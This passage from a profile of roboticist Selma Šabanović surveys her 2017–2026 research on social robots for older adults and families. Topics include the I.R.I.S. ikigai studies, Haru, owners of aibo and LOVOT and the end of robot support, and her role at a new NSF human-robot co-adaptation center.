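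Šabanović's own work on mutual shaping had the same gap, and she acknowledged in 2010 that it gave designers no direct guidance. A collection of methods comes closer to providing that guidance, although a team still has to decide which method suits its project and whom to involve.

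## Robots for older adults and families, and the current post, 2017–2026

Šabanović is now a full professor. She was probably promoted after January 2022, when a magazine interview, Freudenberg Sealing Technologies' *We Talk About Robotics as Though It Were off in the Future* (2022), still listed her as an associate professor. The timing is uncertain because magazines sometimes print outdated biographies.

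Much of her research in this period concerns robots that people might keep for years. Its questions include what a robot can offer after the novelty wears off and what its owner does when it breaks, which the seven-week study of PARO in a nursing home was too short to answer.

### A robot for talking about purpose

On her homepage, Šabanović associates at least 15 papers with I.R.I.S., more than with any other robot. The name stands for Interactive Robot for Ikigai Support Experience, and *ikigai* is Japanese for a sense of purpose or meaning in life. According to Ikigai Tribe's *Can robots help enhance the quality of life for older adults?*, the researchers created I.R.I.S. by modifying and renaming QT, a programmable humanoid made by LuxAI. Šabanović and David Crandall, another Indiana professor, led the work with their students and the Toyota Research Institute, according to Indiana University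 Media School's *Luddy Professors Use AI to Provide Hope for Older Adults*.

Psychologists distinguish happiness, meaning pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, from the well-being that comes from meaning, accomplishment and personal growth. Designers of robots for older people had mostly aimed for happiness. In *Finding ikigai*, Randall, Joshi and colleagues (2022) cited research linking a sense of purpose to lower mortality and fewer chronic conditions. They also pointed out that people can lose their sources of purpose when they retire, fall ill or see their children leave home. The link does not prove that finding a purpose makes people healthier, because healthy people also find it easier to do things that matter to them.

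Randall and colleagues asked how older Americans experience meaning and whether a robot could help. They interviewed 17 people aged 65 or over, eight online and nine at an assisted living facility. They also ran two online surveys with 50 responses each; 24 of the 76 respondents completed both. Online participants watched a video, just under four minutes long, of a robot called QT. At the facility, people talked with the robot for about five minutes while a researcher chose its lines from a prepared set. QT might suggest calling someone, propose some exercises, or ask the person to think of one thing they were proud of that day.

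People often found meaning in their families, in daily activities and in helping others, and their first impressions of QT were mostly favourable. But those who lived alone were less willing to have a robot at home, although they are the obvious users for a companion robot. For them, companionship and happiness were also less closely correlated with meaning, so a robot that kept them company would not necessarily give them a sense of purpose. *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance*, a study of older adults in Japan, makes the related point that designers need to know who would accept such a robot as well as who would benefit most.

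The American participants were not representative of older people. The online participants had an average age of 68 and regularly used phones and the internet, and staff at the facility helped recruit high-functioning residents. None of the participants had lived with QT, so the study could not show whether a robot adds meaning to a person's life.

In Japan the team started with people who promote ikigai as paid staff, volunteers or scholars. For *Making Meaning Together* (2023), Kamino, Hsu and colleagues interviewed 12 of them. Six were trained advisers aged 68 to 80, who organised community cafés, lectures and walks for other older people. The others were two academics, two people from a senior citizens' college and two from local welfare councils. Eleven of the 15 prepared questions came before any mention of technology, which let the experts describe what already worked without it.

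Ten people then took part in pairs in five co-design workshops. After watching a video of QT, they suggested uses for it at three levels of ikigai taken from the advisers' training. First-person ikigai concerns only oneself, as in learning a skill. Second-person ikigai involves people one is close to, such as grandchildren, and third-person ikigai means contributing to the community.

The most popular idea in the interviews, from six of the 12 experts, was a robot that would talk or listen. The experts also generally liked a robot that would tell people about local activities and put them in touch with others. One expert feared "robot-loss", the distress an owner might feel if the machine suddenly failed. Others thought that people who depended on a robot might become afraid of talking to humans, and one adviser objected that pet robots made older people feel treated like children. In four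 of the five workshops, participants doubted that older people could hear or understand QT's voice.

These objections are useful, and participants could also say what QT should do, but the team had chosen the robot before the workshops began. In 2010 Šabanović criticised companies for building a technology first and looking for a use afterwards, and the workshops only partly avoided that problem.

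Seven of the experts connected the government's promotion of ikigai with the cost of welfare, medicine and nursing, because active older people may need less care. A robot designed on their advice could end up serving the aim of saving public money as well as its owner's idea of a good life.

Later studies tried out conversations with a robot. In *Realizing a Life Well Lived* (Randall, Saga and colleagues, 2023), 15 older adults took part in four sessions of guided self-reflection. Eleven reported a change in their sense of meaning, their happiness or their wish to make positive changes in life.

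In *Let's Talk About You* (2024), Hsu, Khoo and colleagues then removed the hidden operator who had run an earlier prototype. Their robot asked scripted questions about topics such as accomplishments, goals and the recent past, then used a large language model to generate follow-up questions that responded to each person's answers. They tested it with 19 older adults in a laboratory and at two care facilities. The mixture of simple, detailed questions and generated follow-ups led to enjoyable, in-depth conversations, but the robot needed to be able to offer suggestions when participants could not recall events or people that mattered to them.

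That weakness matters because Šabanović also presents I.R.I.S. as a robot for people with dementia, and Jack Bassett made an hour-long documentary about this use. In *Let's make up a story*, Hsu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead used a robot that improvises stories with older adults, which relies less on their remembering their own lives accurately.

The studies from 2023 and 2024 show that a robot can start a conversation about purpose and that the conversation makes some people feel better, but they don't show a lasting effect on anyone's ikigai. Showing that would require following people for months and comparing the robot with, for example, a regular visitor who asked the same questions.

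### Haru and family life

The lab's work with families centres on Haru, a tabletop robot from a collaboration with Honda Research Institute. Šabanović lists at least 11 papers on it. Researchers have used Haru to connect children on different continents and have run long-term studies of families living with the robot. This work has raised questions about language, privacy and how to keep children engaged.

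Studying a robot in the family home follows from her reply to the Sharkeys, and it can reveal problems that a laboratory visit would miss. For example, a robot that talks with a child at home has to listen, so it may also pick up the parents' conversation.

In 2026 the HRI conference and CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, accepted six papers from Šabanović and her colleagues. The topics included using robots to help people learn to deal with other cultures and using social robots to safeguard children's welfare. The second use is hard to reconcile with family privacy, since a robot could notice that a child was at risk only by observing what happened at home.

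### Robots that people keep, repair or give up

Šabanović also studies robots that companies already sell. With Waki Kamino, the lead researcher on the Japanese ikigai study, and Malte Jung of Cornell University, she wrote about people in Japan who own aibo, RoBoHoN or LOVOT. Sony's aibo is a robot dog, Sharp's RoBoHoN is a small humanoid that works as a phone, and Groove X's LOVOT is a soft, warm robot that doesn't resemble any particular animal. *Constructing a Social Life with Robots* (Kamino, Jung and Šabanović, 2024) won the prize for best paper in the studies category at HRI 2024.

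The three researchers started from the sociological view that people create social life through repeated encounters, each building on earlier ones. Designers, by contrast, usually think of a social robot as a collection of features, such as a face, a voice and a set of responses. The researchers did fieldwork in homes, cafés, robot shops, owners' meetups and company events. The companies gave the robots familiar features, but also had staff demonstrate how to interact with them and held events where owners could meet. Owners fitted the robots into their daily routines and made friends through them.

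On this account, a robot's social abilities depend partly on people who never touch its software. Designers who test only the machine will miss their contribution. The owners' enthusiasm also warrants some caution, because an event where people agree that a robot is something to live with and nurture is good marketing for the company that sells it.

In a related paper from the same year, *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung asked what happens when a robot gets old. Kamino interviewed 13 owners aged 31 to 76 around Tokyo, and representatives of Sharp, Groove X and A-FUN, a repair company founded by a former Sony engineer. A-FUN began repairing old AIBO dogs in 2014, eight years after Sony announced the end of the original line, and holds funerals for those it cannot fix.

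Some owners were stocking up on spare parts. One had chosen an aibo over a real dog to avoid the grief of losing a pet, and was now afraid that Sony would end support for it. Most were more worried that the robot would outlive them. Three friends had promised to look after each other's aibos. Another owner, before buying her LOVOT, had asked what would happen to it after her death.

One man had inherited his mother's aibo, which misidentified him as his mother and kept coming to look for her. He and his wife found this so painful that they erased its memory. His wife knew the dog was a machine but still explained how anxious she was about its future. She then laughed and added that she switched it on and off whenever it suited her.

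Kamino had met these owners during the earlier fieldwork, so they were probably more devoted than most buyers. People who had stopped using their robot after a month would be unlikely to attend a meetup. The paper is good evidence of how attachment can last and what owners give up for it, but not of how often such attachment occurs.

*A Robot's Life is Over When People Give Up*, which was nominated for best user studies paper at HRI 2025, is about the "socio-technical infrastructure" for sustaining consumer robots, which includes the people and services a robot depends on as well as its parts. Šabanović gives the example of the home robot Moxie, whose future came into doubt when its maker went bankrupt and its servers faced a possible shutdown. A company's bankruptcy could therefore make a robot unusable even if its hardware still worked.

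This makes the Japanese expert's fear of "robot-loss" more serious for a project like I.R.I.S. The more an older person relies on a robot for a sense of purpose, the more harm a company can do by ending support for it. One of the lab's 2026 papers, on the modular co-design of sustainable robots, addresses the problem through design.

### What counts as a robot

In the January 2022 interview with the corporate magazine of Freudenberg Sealing Technologies, Šabanović said that experts define robots slightly differently, but that for her a robot has a body, perceives its surroundings and responds to them physically. By this definition, a factory arm that repeats a fixed movement is automation, but it becomes a robot if it has sensors and a program that reacts to them.

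She first said that smart speakers were not robots because they do not move. When the interviewer pointed out that they can switch on lights and adjust blinds, she agreed that they could count as robots within a smart home. She also included cars with parking assistance or cruise control. On this basis, she said that people already interact with robots in everyday life, although they talk about robotics as if it belonged to the future.

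Šabanović's view of people attributing feelings to robots depended on the situation. People do this without meaning to, and when a robot moves towards a light, someone soon says that it "loves" the light. She saw no harm in a lonely older person attributing feelings to PARO, because its makers designed it to have a positive effect. Soldiers who do the same with a bomb-disposal robot put themselves in danger, presumably because they may hesitate to sacrifice it. A general rule about whether robots should seem to have feelings would therefore not be much use.

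She also wanted future generations to learn that robots are not people, even when they simulate emotions. The experience of aibo owners suggests that such teaching would have limits, since they knew aibo was a robot and some still grieved in advance for the loss of theirs.

Šabanović said that developers used to test a robot on ten employees in the laboratory, which could leave out the people it was for. Smart speakers often fail to understand children, and older people speak and hear differently from younger adults. Unless designers ask early what the robot should do and where its data comes from, they may exclude entire social groups. Young engineers could easily overlook problems such as the doubts about QT's voice in the Japanese workshops.

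She said the Roomba succeeded because it has a clear purpose and its owners do not expect much more from it. Asked for her vision of the future, she said people should first decide what they want to accomplish with technology, and base laws and rules on that. She said technology should improve lives socially, economically and psychologically, and "should not be an end in itself".

In 2025 Karolina Zawieska criticised the conviction that social robots are already part of daily life. She had also co-edited *Towards HRI of Everyday Life*, a collection of research on the subject. One of its articles, *Towards a conceptualisation and critique of everyday life in HRI* (2023), notes that researchers increasingly discuss daily life with social robots, and treats "everyday life" as an idea that needs analysis.

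Zawieska and Šabanović are mostly talking about different machines, so they disagree less than they might seem to. Šabanović's examples were cars, vacuum cleaners and delivery robots. She called the Roomba's success relatively unique, said service robots had spread more slowly than people expected, and thought robots wandering around in human form were still a long way off. Robots are certainly part of daily life if cruise control makes a car a robot, but people can use such a car without wanting a machine that talks to them.

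Some disagreement could remain over robots such as PARO and LOVOT, which are clearly part of daily life for the people in Šabanović's studies. But the three consumer robots she studied with Kamino and Jung are mainly available in Japan, and their devoted owners do not represent everyone else. The evidence supports Zawieska's caution on that narrower point.

### The current post

Šabanović still directs R-House and teaches at Indiana. ACM named her a Distinguished Member in 2025. Her July 2026 CV lists 218 publications, including 47 journal articles and 98 conference papers.

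On 15 April 2026 she gave a seminar called "From Design to Meaning: How Robots Gain Value in Use" at the Spanish National Research Council's artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona. The title reflects the consumer studies' argument that a robot's value also depends on what people do with it after they buy it. Her hosts, the institute's SocialMinds lab, then held several hours of discussion on responsible robotics, which Kamino and Anna Dobrosovestnova, among others, attended.

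Most recently, she became Indiana's campus lead and director of participatory community engagement for the Center for Human and Robot Co-Adaptation. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) chose the center as one of three new Science and Technology Centers in 2026. The University of Texas at Austin leads it, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yale, Indiana, Utah and Tufts as partners. According to UT Austin's *UT To Lead NSF Center*, 39 researchers will take part. The companies involved include Amazon, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the humanoid robot maker Apptronik.

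The award is for $30 million over five years from 1 September 2026, and the center can compete for up to five more years. Joydeep Biswas, a computer scientist at Texas, is the director. Šabanović is not among the four co-investigators named in the NSF award record, so her influence will come through the Indiana site and the work with communities.

The researchers use "co-adaptation" to mean that people and robots adjust to each other over months and years. Biswas's team gives the example of a robot that sets the table before anyone asks and puts out soup spoons because the household is making chili. People would also learn what to ask the robot for and how to ask.

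The researchers will study how robots can keep learning new skills from a few demonstrations. They will also study how one person and one robot come to trust each other to the right degree, and how robots can work with groups and follow a community's norms. The work on groups and norms is close to the experiments on groups of robots that Šabanović began at Indiana.

The center will test its robots in houses, student dormitories, cafés, a museum, a rehabilitation hospital and homes for older people. She and her Carnegie Mellon colleagues recommended testing in such settings in 2006, but the center has far more time and money to do it. Co-adaptation also resembles mutual shaping, but it mostly concerns the people and robots in a particular place, while mutual shaping covers the companies, funders and governments that decide which robots exist.

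That wider question is most likely to come up in her own job. UT Austin promises that community members will be able to influence how, when and where the center deploys its robots, and an ethics board will develop procedures for consent and for opting out. But the university does not clearly promise a community any say in whether it gets a robot at all, and it is hard for one person to opt out of a robot in a shared dining room.

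In spring 2027 Šabanović plans to teach a new undergraduate course, "Robots in Society". According to its description, the idea of an "age of robots" comes from stories told in the media, laboratories, boardrooms and government offices. This puts her closer to Zawieska's view than the 2022 interview might suggest. Students will work in teams on a piece of speculative design fiction and report on a book about robots. One option is Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator, a robot bought as a companion for a girl, ends up in a scrapyard. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung had used the same novel to introduce their study of what owners do with robots at the end of the robots' lives.
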